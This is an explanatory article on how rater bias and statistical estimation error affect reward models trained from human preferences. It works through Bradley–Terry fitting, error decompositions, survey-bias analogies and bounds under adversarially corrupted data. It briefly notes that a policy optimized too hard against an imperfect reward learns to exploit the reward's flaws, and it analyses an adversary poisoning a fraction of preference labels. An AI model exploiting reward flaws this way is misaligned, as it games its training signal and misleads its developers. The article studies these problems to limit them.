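# Human-Feedback Bias and Statistical Estimation Error in Learning from Preferences

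## What kinds of error arise when an AI learns from human preferences?

Learning from human preferences trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output instead of a written definition of good output. Developers use it mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Clarity, tact and a sensible amount of detail are hard to put into a formula, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The method turns many such choices into a score and trains the system to score well, so mistakes in the choices carry over into the score. Some of these mistakes cancel out as developers collect more choices, but others remain no matter how many they collect.

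Human feedback is one of several ingredients in training. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can base the reward on the result. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat these checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback because they do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone. Developers still use preference data to train frontier models. For example, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them among the text for reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is unknown how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems.

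### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using example answers that people have written. Preference learning comes next and starts with comparisons.

A judge (also called a "rater", "annotator" or "labeller") reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a current source. The judge preferred the second answer, possibly because it was right, because it was longer or because it sounded careful, but the label doesn't record the reason.

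The preferred answer may still be wrong because, as Lambert points out, it is only better than the alternatives shown. Some early projects asked judges to rate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but then kept only which answer they preferred. Labels are also expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor comes to about $500,000.

Developers next fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. The fitted model can score answers that no person has seen. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot, called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a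 policy optimized too strongly for an imperfect score will learn to produce answers that score well because of the score's flaws. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It relies on the same assumption about how judges choose, so errors in the labels affect the policy under both methods.

### The Bradley–Terry model

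That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with a number for each competitor that he called its "playing strength", and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

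The chance that A wins depends only on how far its score exceeds B's. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Adding five points to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. To fit the model, developers find the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable.

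The formula allows for mistakes. When A leads by one point, it gives judges a 27% chance of picking B. But it has no term for mistakes that favour one kind of answer. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) say the assumption is that each comparison is "a noisy but unbiased measurement of the quality gap", and they think it rarely holds. Judges also respond to length, formatting, or a name that signals a gender or an ethnicity.

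### The target judgement

Labels are biased only relative to a target judgement, which is the judgement that developers want the feedback to reveal. For example, judges may favour the longer of two answers even when the extra length adds nothing. Their labels are unbiased if the developer wants to know what people like at first glance, but biased if the developer wants to know what those same people would choose after reading both answers closely. The amount of bias may be different again if the target is an expert's verdict or a fact that someone can look up.

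In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) sorts the possible targets by the role that annotators play. In the first role, annotators extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the second, annotators supply evidence, either about a fact or about what their community believes. In the third, they hold a kind of authority, as a representative panel whose choice settles the matter. Since there is no right answer independent of the panel's choice, "bias" can mean fewer things in this role, chiefly that the panel does not represent the population or that the questions failed to draw out what its members think. Coyne's complaint that developers seldom say which role they have in mind seems fair. Testing annotators against the designers' own answers makes sense for the first role but very little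 sense for the third.

Sometimes an annotator has no preference for the AI to learn. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue from sixty years of survey research that people often answer questions on which they hold no view. They also note that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An annotator who always takes it to mean informative will look reliable, but will be measuring the wrong thing if the developer meant emotionally supportive. Groups of raters can also disagree for good reasons, and then someone has to choose whose judgments count.

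### Three parts of the error

Once there is a target, the error of a learned reward splits into parts. Take a pair of answers, A and B, and consider four versions of the gap between their scores:

- the learned gap, which the reward model gives after training on n labels;
- the limit gap, which the same type of model would give after training on unlimited labels from the same judges;
- the label gap, which would exactly reproduce how often those judges pick A;
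- the target gap, which the target judgement warrants.

Then

learned gap − target gap = (learned gap − limit gap) + (limit gap − label gap) + (label gap − target gap)

The terms on the right are, in order, sampling error, approximation error and systematic error. The equation always holds because the intermediate gaps cancel, though terms with opposite signs can partly offset each other. The textbook split, as in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), has only the first two terms, called estimation error and approximation error. It treats the process that generates the labels as the truth, so a third term is needed when the feedback comes from fallible judges.

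Sampling error shrinks with more labels. Under standard conditions, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it. A larger model does not reduce this error and can increase it, because a more flexible model has more ways to fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

Approximation error arises when a model cannot express the preferences in the labels, so collecting more labels does not reduce it. A larger network usually does. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) states that the error vanishes for many kinds of deep network, which can approximate any function, but this slightly overstates the case for reward models. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, however large the network. Fang and colleagues point out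 that ten answers make 45 pairs, each with its own win probability, while the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters to describe them. Reducing this error requires a different form of model.

Systematic error does not shrink with more labels or a larger network. Ferrara and colleagues represent it as a constant that a judge adds to the score of any answer with some attribute, such as length. Suppose a short, correct answer deserves a one-point lead over a long, vague one. Unbiased judges would pick the short answer 73% of the time. If every judge adds 1.5 points to the long answer for its length, the short answer trails by half a point and judges pick it 38% of the time. More labels make the estimate of that 38% more precise, and a larger network reproduces it more faithfully. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) similarly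 states that no learner can recover the true reward exactly from numerical ratings whose bias has an unknown, nonzero average.

Statisticians use the word "bias" in a slightly different sense. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines it as the average estimate minus the true value, and gives the usual identity that an estimate's mean squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance. A fitting procedure can estimate what judges say on average without statistical bias and still reproduce all of the judges' own bias.

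Whether a mistake becomes sampling error or systematic error depends on whether annotators share it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model a label as the true answer plus errors from the item, the annotator and the moment. A tired annotator may mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in the next, and repeated labels average out such errors. An annotator without medical knowledge may get a claim about vitamin D wrong every time, so diluting that mistake requires labels from other annotators with different gaps in their knowledge. An item that misleads nearly everyone produces an error that averaging cannot remove. Errors from the moment can also be shared. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators who work under the same conditions may drift in the same direction, and checking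 whether they agree with one another will not remove the drift.

A fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind gives a sense of how much rating error is noise and how much is systematic. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people judge whether 1,918 sentences from an AI system's answers were accurate, then compared their verdicts with labels from more trusted raters (gold labels). Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over the five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Pooling removed some noise but left the vote wrong on almost a fifth of the sentences. That remainder measures systematic error only roughly, because five or six votes can leave some noise, the gold labels may contain mistakes, and the experimenters counted ties as "inaccurate".

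Inconsistency can also push ratings in a particular direction. In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been directionless noise, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. We can't infer from the shift which group of annotators was closer to any particular target.

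### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Writers on all of these errors call some of them irreducible, and they do not mean the same thing by it.

One kind of irreducible error arises in predicting single labels. If judges pick A over B 73% of the time, no one can predict the next judge's choice with more than 73% accuracy. *Mathematics of Data Science* includes an additional irreducible term for this reason when the task is to predict a new observation, but not when it is to estimate a fixed quantity. The learned ranking can still correctly place A above B, and with enough labels, the gap between them can be estimated as precisely as needed. A reward model that matches new labels on only 73% of such pairs may therefore have no flaw.

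Some error also can't be removed without changing the class of model. For example, a model that gives each option a single score can't represent rock–paper–scissors preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In the remaining case, the judges lean one way. In the example of the short and long answers, a reward model that has learned the 38% perfectly will predict new labels from the same judges as well as possible, but it will rank the two answers in the wrong order. This is the case that matters for the error floor, which is the error against the target judgement that remains as the number of labels grows without limit and the feedback process stays the same. With a flexible enough model, the floor consists entirely of systematic error.

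### Scalable oversight

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not reduce the error caused by bias in human judgments, so reducing it requires changing how people judge. Scalable oversight methods help people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's answers and a human decides between them. Other methods give the judge AI-written critiques or break a hard question into easier ones. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, such methods should produce feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. Jain and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind calls this "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also refer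 to checking a very large number of outputs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using these protocols in production.

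## Why does more data not remove a bias?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a medical question and it drafts two answers, one correct but hedged and the other wrong but confident. A careful evaluator with time to look things up would prefer the correct answer 60% of the time, because hedging annoys even careful people and they sometimes miss the mistake. The developer wants feedback that reflects this evaluator's judgement, so the target is 60%. But the raters who label the pair are in a hurry and prefer the correct answer only 45% of the time. Their bias is 15 percentage points, which is enough to rank the wrong answer above the correct one.

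A developer who collects n labels from these raters will find that about 45% of the votes go to the correct answer, give or take some sampling error. The usual size of that sampling error, called the standard error, is √(0.45 × 0.55 / n). The total error is the typical distance between the estimate and the 60% target, and it combines the two parts:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

| Labels from hurried raters | Standard error | Total error | Chance of ranking the correct answer first |
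|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 15.8 points | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 15.0 points | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 15.0 points | almost 0 |

(The last column counts a tied vote as half a success.)

Going from 100 labels to a million makes the standard error a hundred times smaller but reduces the total error by less than one point. It also makes the ranking worse, because when raters usually choose the wrong answer, the correct one can win a majority only through sampling error, which shrinks with more data. A hurried rater chooses the correct answer 45% of the time. The majority of 11 such labels favours it 37% of the time, and the majority of 100 does so 16% of the time. With 10,000 labels, the chance is below one in a billion billion.

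The bias soon exceeds the sampling error as labels are added. The variance of the estimate (its squared standard error) is 0.2475/n, and the squared bias is 0.15², or 0.0225. The two are equal at n = 11, and by 100 labels the bias accounts for 90% of the mean squared error. Eleven labels from the careful evaluator would estimate the target slightly better than a million from the hurried raters, and would rank the correct answer first about 75% of the time.

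Developers usually collect one or a few labels on each of many pairs, and rarely as many as a hundred on any one pair. The reward model pools these labels by learning what the winning answers have in common. More data still does not remove a bias if the raters lean the same way on all of these pairs. If hurried raters favour confident answers on medicine, law and cookery alike, each new pair adds to the evidence that confidence deserves a high score. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the mistake.

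### Random mistakes and mistakes in one direction

Some wrong labels don't do this kind of damage. Suppose the careful evaluator labels the pair, but faulty software flips one label in five at random. Out of 100 labels, 60 start out in favour of the correct answer. The software flips 12 of those to the wrong answer and 8 of the other 40 to the correct one, which leaves 56 for the correct answer. The correct answer still has the majority, and more labels make that result more certain.

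In the simplest case, hurried raters reach 45% by giving the confident answer a quarter of the votes that should go to the correct one, and making no errors in the other direction. That changes 15 labels out of 100. The faulty software changed 20 but did much less harm, because most of its changes cancelled each other out.

| Source of the labels | Share preferring the correct answer | Score gap | Correct ranking with 100 labels | Correct ranking with 10,000 labels |
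|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful evaluator | 60% | 0.41 | 98% | almost always |
| Careful evaluator, 20% of labels flipped at random | 56% | 0.24 | 89% | almost always |
| Hurried raters | 45% | −0.20 | 16% | almost never |

The score gap is the difference in scores that a Bradley–Terry model would fit to each share, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. Random flips shrink it from 0.41 to 0.24, and the developer needs nearly three times as many labels to be equally sure of the order. The shrinkage is also a systematic error, because even unlimited labels would give a share of 56% instead of the target 60%. The order stays the same but the preference appears weaker, which could matter when the policy has to weigh a little more accuracy against a little more warmth.

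There is an exact condition for when flips reverse an order. Let p be the share of careful votes for the better answer, with p above one half. Let a be the fraction of those votes that flip to the worse answer, and b the fraction of the other votes that flip to the better one. The better answer ends up with p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b of the votes, and it loses its majority when

p × a − (1 − p) × b > p − ½

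The left side is the net share of votes that flip away from the better answer, and the right side is the better answer's lead over an even split. If flips are equally likely in both directions, the order reverses only when more than half of all labels flip. At exactly half, the labels carry no information. If only votes for the better answer flip, then at p = 60% the order reverses once more than a sixth of them flip.

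Bias most easily reverses a preference when two answers are nearly equal in quality. If careful evaluators prefer one answer 51% of the time, switching 2% of its votes to the other answer is enough to reverse the result. If they prefer it 90% of the time, about 44% of its votes would have to switch. The same rater habit can therefore be harmless on most pairs in a dataset and still determine the order on the close pairs.

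A developer who knows the flip rates can undo them. With the faulty software, each recorded share is only 60% as far from 50% as the true share, so a recorded 56% means a true 60%. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) covers the general case, describing the corruption of labels as a table of probabilities that turns true labels into recorded ones. It calls the corruption "reconstructible" if a linear calculation can reverse it. The learner can then train on a corrected loss that has the same average on corrupted labels as the original loss has on clean ones. Errors still shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, but with a larger constant.

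Their analysis also gives a rule for buying data, which is to start with the source that has the lowest price multiplied by the square of this penalty. In the example, labels with 20% random flips are worth buying if they cost less than about a third as much as clean ones.

The same correction works for the hurried raters. If the developer knows that a quarter of the correct answer's votes go to the wrong answer and that none switch the other way, dividing the observed 45% by 0.75 recovers the true 60%. Directed errors can therefore be corrected in principle, but the developer can't learn the fraction from the labels. Raters who misdirect a quarter of those votes on a 60% pair produce the same data as flawless raters on a 45% pair. Van Rooyen and Williamson point out that when two different truths generate identical data and no single action suits both, the worst-case error stays above zero.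 Theorems that claim an error floor build on this observation.

### What a learner converges to when the model is right

A reward model has to estimate much more than a single percentage, so it is worth asking whether the simple arithmetic holds up. The best-known result comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that each answer has d known numerical features, which in practice could come from a language model with its last layer removed. The true score is a weighted sum of the features, and raters choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. The learner fits the weights to the observed choices in the usual way, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the learned weights and the true ones is then at most

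C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant. This is the square-root rate again, and a model with many more features needs proportionally more comparisons. The constant grows when the gaps between scores can be very large. Raters then agree almost unanimously, and near-unanimous votes reveal little about whether a gap is large or enormous.

The "true" weights in the theorem are those of the reward that generates the labels, which the paper describes as "provided by a human". Suppose the hurried raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, except that they add 0.61 points to any confident answer. The correct answer's lead over a confident wrong one then falls from 0.41 to −0.20, and its share of the votes falls from 60% to 45%. If confidence is one of the d features, or some combination of them captures it, every assumption of the theorem still holds. The learner will converge on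 the raters' weights, including the bonus for confidence, at the rate the theorem gives. The theorem therefore shows that more data reduces sampling error, but not that the raters are right.

A second problem arises even with perfect raters. Zhu and colleagues measure the distance between weights only along the directions that the comparisons cover. If the dataset contains few comparisons involving poetry, the bound allows large errors about poetry. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer will tend to choose answers with such errors, because a rarely compared answer can get a high score by chance. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible actions in which this policy loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A cautious version, which lowers each action's score in proportion to its uncertainty, does converge. The paper suggests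 that the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point in ordinary RLHF has a similar effect.

A developer can fix poor coverage by collecting the missing kind of comparison, as long as they can tell which kind is missing. But new comparisons don't remove rater bias if the same hurried people label them.

### What a learner converges to when the model is wrong

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't describe real choices exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the usual training method finds in that case. They show that the training objective equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all the pairs that raters compare, of

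p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here p is the actual probability that raters prefer the first answer, and q is the model's predicted probability. The expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the set of scores whose predicted probabilities have the smallest KL divergence from the raters' actual ones. This closest fit is called the KL projection, and it is exact only if some set of scores can reproduce the raters' probabilities.

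In the earlier rock–paper–scissors pattern, suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the closest Bradley–Terry model gives the three answers equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Each prediction is off by ten percentage points, and collecting more data does not reduce that error.

The compromise also depends on which pairs the developer collects, because each pair counts in proportion to its frequency. If the data contain hardly any comparisons of C with A, the other two pairs largely determine the fit, which puts A well above C. It then predicts that raters will choose A over C 69% of the time, when they actually do so 40% of the time. A million more comparisons in the same proportions would produce the same wrong prediction, while a different mix of pairs would change it.

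Pukdee and colleagues tested this with simulated data. They generated 16 random items, each usable as a prompt or an answer, and used a small neural network to give every prompt and answer a score between −1 and 1. In one condition, the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula with those scores. In the other, they shifted the choice probabilities so that no set of scores could reproduce them. Each answer gained as much in some match-ups as it lost in others, so the closest Bradley–Terry model still had the original scores. The frequency of each pair also stayed the same. They then trained networks of the same design on samples of increasing size and averaged the results over five runs.

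| Comparisons | Error in scores, formula holds | Error in scores, formula fails | Error in choice probabilities, formula holds | Error in choice probabilities, formula fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

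The scores approached the same values in both conditions, as the theory predicts, but the predicted choice probabilities were less accurate where the formula failed. At 32,768 comparisons, their average error was 7.2 points in that condition and 2.9 points where the formula held. The larger error was still falling slowly at the largest sample, so the experiment shows a persistent gap between the conditions more clearly than a plateau. Some error must remain where the formula failed, though, because the choices were constructed so that no set of scores could match them.

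This experiment tests the effect of using the wrong class of model, not the effect of biased judges. Its only target is the simulated choices, and the last two columns measure how far the model is from them, so the remaining error is approximation error in the terms of the earlier split. Hurried raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a bonus for confidence would look like the condition in which the formula holds. A developer would see the error in predicted choices fall towards zero and might conclude that all was well. No column would show the 15-point gap between the raters and the careful evaluator, because the training objective includes the raters' 45% but not the evaluator's 60%.

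In another simulation, Pukdee and colleagues spread the scores out more evenly, so that even the closest answers were further apart, and the learner ranked answers more accurately. This advantage faded as the samples grew. The shrunken gap from random flips should behave the same way, in that it requires more labels but a developer can make up for it by collecting them.

### Biases that change the order and biases that keep it

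Whether more data removes a bias depends partly on the form of the bias. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* compares two models of a biased rater who gives numerical ratings.

In the older of the two, the rating equals the true reward plus noise plus a constant for that answer, like the bonuses for length and confidence in the earlier examples. A bonus that is the same for every answer doesn't change their ranking. But if the worse answer's bonus exceeds the better answer's by more than the difference in their true rewards, a learner will choose the worse answer even with unlimited ratings.

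The paper's alternative is a distortion that depends only on the true reward. It can stretch or squeeze the rating scale, but a better answer always gets a higher average rating than a worse one. In the paper's example, the average rating is the square of the true reward, so an answer worth 0.9 averages 0.81 and an answer worth 0.3 averages 0.09, roughly as a harsh critic might rate them. Because the order stays the same, a learner with enough data on every option can still find the best one.

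Recovering the reward may take a lot of data, however. Squaring brings low rewards closer together, so 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.04 and 0.01. The learner has to take a square root to recover the reward, and near zero this turns a small error in the squared reward into a much larger error in the reward. With n ratings, the error in the average rating shrinks like 1/√n, so the error in the recovered reward can shrink as slowly as the square root of that, n^(−1/4). Halving the error then takes 16 times as many ratings instead of 4. The paper also shows that if some options are rare in the data, a standard cautious algorithm that knows only the variance of the noise can fail however large the dataset is.

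The paper favours the second model because a rater's bias should not prevent them from identifying the best action on average. This is a fairly generous assumption about real raters. If the distortion depends only on true quality, then two equally good answers must get the same average rating, whatever their length, tone or formatting. A rater who rates confident answers higher for their confidence breaks this rule. So do the hurried raters in the running example, because an order-preserving distortion could turn a 60% preference into 52% or 80%, but never into 45% or anything else below one half.

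The second model seems much more plausible for differences in how people use a rating scale, such as reluctance to give top marks, than for judgements that depend on something other than quality.

Asking for comparisons instead of ratings removes any bias that applies equally to both answers. A rater who marks everything two points too high will still compare answers correctly. Beyond that, *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* finds no general advantage for comparisons. When it puts the same distortion into the Bradley–Terry formula, in a simple case with two options, ratings need fewer samples than comparisons unless the ratings are very noisy. The paper infers from the practical success of comparisons that real comparisons probably carry less bias than real ratings. That is possible, but comparisons are also popular because they are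 easy to collect, so their popularity is weak evidence about how biased they are.

### Very large surveys

Survey statisticians have dealt with the same arithmetic in practice for decades, and they sometimes have an official count to check their estimates against, which AI developers usually lack.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for how far a survey's average lies from the average of the whole population:

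error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ measures how much people differ from one another. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether a person's answer gets into the data and what that answer is. ρ is close to zero in a proper random sample, but not when supporters of one candidate are slightly less willing to talk to pollsters.

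From a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated the correlation ρ at about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. Even a correlation this small would make answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. A larger biased dataset gives a narrower margin of error around the wrong number, which Meng calls the "Big Data Paradox".

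The COVID-19 vaccines allowed a sharper test, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept a running count of the doses people had received. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys. A survey by Facebook and the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University collected about 250,000 responses a week. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. The third, by Axios and Ipsos, collected only about 1,000 per wave, but it recruited people from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none at home.

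In May 2021, the Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one vaccine dose, 17 percentage points above the CDC's figure of 53% (Harvard, 2021). Household Pulse was 14 points too high. The small Axios–Ipsos survey was about 4 points too high, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's count may be slightly off, but even with a 5% error, the Facebook survey was at least 14 points too high.

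Bradley and colleagues express the effect of bias as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, it was less than 10. Similarly, in the running example, a 15-point bias made an estimate from a million hurried labels about as accurate as one from 11 careful labels.

The result also holds in another country, against a different official count. In India in 2021, an international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 respondents, and the CVoter survey had 2,700. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the larger survey missed the official vaccination rate by 37 percentage points on average and the smaller one by 14. The 2023 preprint of the same study reports median effective sample sizes of 2 for the larger survey and 9 for the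 smaller one.

The bias was also hard to correct. The Facebook survey adjusted its results for age and gender but not for education, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, which explains some of its error. But Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and still missed by 14 points. A small sample doesn't prevent bias either. Bradley and colleagues examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure.

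Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, dispute some of this in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier draft of the study. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that they designed it to detect changes over time and differences between places, which a steady bias would not distort. By early May 2021, its ranking of the states agreed well with the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.8. They calculate that by the summer, ranking the states as accurately would have required a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people. Bradley and colleagues also find that the rankings had improved greatly by May, but note that the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

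Both sides seem to have a point. A bias that affects two things equally cancels out when one compares them. If hurried raters overvalue confidence, their labels may still be a good guide to which of two equally confident answers is better, and more labels help with that comparison. But the labels mislead when the answers differ in confidence. The effective sample size of a preference dataset, like that of a survey, therefore depends on the question that someone uses the data to answer.

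The comparison with surveys is limited because Meng's formula describes errors that come from who answers, and these disappear if everyone does. The formula assumes that the answers themselves are trustworthy, and Meng describes biased answers as a much harder problem. Reinhart and Tibshirani give an example in which the sample is random and half the population is vaccinated, but the interviewer is so intimidating that everybody claims to be. The survey overestimates the vaccination rate by 50 percentage points, and would do so even if the interviewer visited every home in the country.

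Feedback for AI systems can suffer from both problems. Raters may not resemble the people whose preferences the developer cares about, and more careful recruiting should help with that. But the hurried raters in the running example are more like the people facing the interviewer. A perfectly representative panel of them would still prefer the correct answer 45% of the time, and to change that the developer would have to give them more time, better information or some other help.

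## When is the floor truly irreducible?

An error is irreducible when two possible targets call for different behaviour but would produce the same feedback. Biased feedback alone does not make an error irreducible. For example, more labels from the hurried raters do not remove their bias, but a developer who knew its size could correct for it with simple arithmetic.

Three recent papers present theorems about limits of this kind. None establishes a floor for real human feedback, although correcting a mistake in one of the theorems makes it stronger.

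### Two worlds with the same feedback

The proof is short. Suppose a developer cannot rule out either of two worlds, which differ in the target judgement. For any behaviour a that the trained system might end up with, let L₁(a) be how much worse a does in world 1 than the best possible behaviour there, and define L₂(a) likewise for world 2. Assume that the raters' labels have the same distribution in both worlds, and that no behaviour suits both, so there is a fixed Δ > 0 such that L₁(a) + L₂(a) ≥ Δ for every a.

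The learner collects n labels and settles on a behaviour. Because the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so does the behaviour. Its average losses therefore satisfy

average L₁ + average L₂ = average (L₁ + L₂) ≥ Δ

and at least one of the two is Δ/2 or more. The number of labels doesn't appear in the argument, and neither does the size of the network. This is the simplest case of what statisticians call Le Cam's two-point method.

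Both assumptions matter. If one behaviour suits both worlds, the ambiguity does no harm. For example, a developer who can't tell whether careful evaluators prefer an answer 60% or 80% of the time can still train the system to give that answer. And if the labels have different distributions in the two worlds, a learner given both distributions can tell the worlds apart with enough independent labels. This also holds for any finite list of possible targets. When the list is infinite, some targets may be so similar that no fixed number of labels separates them all, but very similar targets usually call for similar behaviour.

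The floor depends on what the developer knows as well as on the raters. The hurried raters' 45% is consistent with a true share of either 45% or 60%. If the developer can rule out one of these, the floor disappears, even though the raters and their labels have not changed.

The bound also applies only to the worse of the two worlds. A learner that trusts its raters loses nothing if they are right. If the developer thinks world 1 is 90% likely and world 2 is 10% likely, the floor on the average loss is a tenth of Δ, compared with half of Δ at even odds. But more labels will not change those probabilities, because every label is equally likely in both worlds.

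### Noise and narrow channels

Information accumulates across repeated labels about the same target, so noise in human feedback and the little information in a single choice between two answers are not enough to establish a floor.

Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers, A and B, only 51% of the time. If A and B are equally likely to be better at the outset, a single label provides about 0.0003 of the one bit needed to settle the question. But A gets 51% of the labels on average if it is better and 49% if it is worse, so enough independent labels will reveal the difference. The majority of 10,000 labels is right about 98% of the time, and the majority of 40,000 is right more than 99.99% of the time.

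If a rater always picks the longer answer, the labels contain no noise, but even an unlimited number of them would not show whether the longer answer is better.

### Tampered data

Some of the clearest floors come from research on data that an adversary has altered. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner given a fixed set of records, each showing an action and the reward that followed. The adversary can inspect the records and replace up to a fraction ε of them with anything.

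To see the ambiguity, suppose an adversary may have changed up to 50 of 1,000 recorded comparisons between two options.

| Option | Records | Recorded successes | Success rate if nobody tampered | Success rate if the adversary turned 50 of X's failures into successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 75 | 75% | 25% |
| Y | 900 | 450 | 50% | 50% |

A learner loses 25 percentage points by choosing X if the adversary tampered with the data, or by choosing Y if nobody did. Even with a million records in the same proportions, the learner could not tell which case it was in. The possible loss is much larger than 5 points because an adversary who changes only 5% of the data can change half of the records about X.

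The general result relies on this concentration of the damage. With d options, at least one accounts for no more than 1/d of the records. An adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of all records, and targets only that option, can corrupt at least a fraction d × ε of its records, or all of them if d × ε is more than one. Zhang and colleagues prove that in a task with H steps, no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of d × H × ε. They also give an algorithm for data that cover every option well. Its error bound has one part that shrinks with more data and another, proportional to ε, that remains even with infinite data.

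They also show that without good coverage, a learner that isn't told whether its data are clean or corrupted cannot be safe in both settings. To approach the best choice on every clean dataset, it has to treat the records in the table as accurate and pick X, which is the wrong choice if the adversary tampered with them. The construction fails for a learner that can run its own trials, because it can try X and Y equally often, and the adversary then has no rarely tried option in which to hide the damage.

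*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) extends this work to preferences. Here the adversary can corrupt a fraction ε of the comparisons by flipping their labels or altering the items compared. The learner fits a reward model while leaving out the fraction ε of comparisons that fit it worst, since these may be corrupted. It then chooses a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the fitted rewards.

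The error again has one part that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons and a second part that depends only on ε. If the comparisons cover every direction well, the second part is almost proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions on coverage, it grows like √ε or ε^(1/4). With 1% of the comparisons corrupted, √ε is 10% and ε^(1/4) is about 32%, before multiplying by constants that may be large. These are upper bounds on the error of particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might still improve on the weaker bounds.

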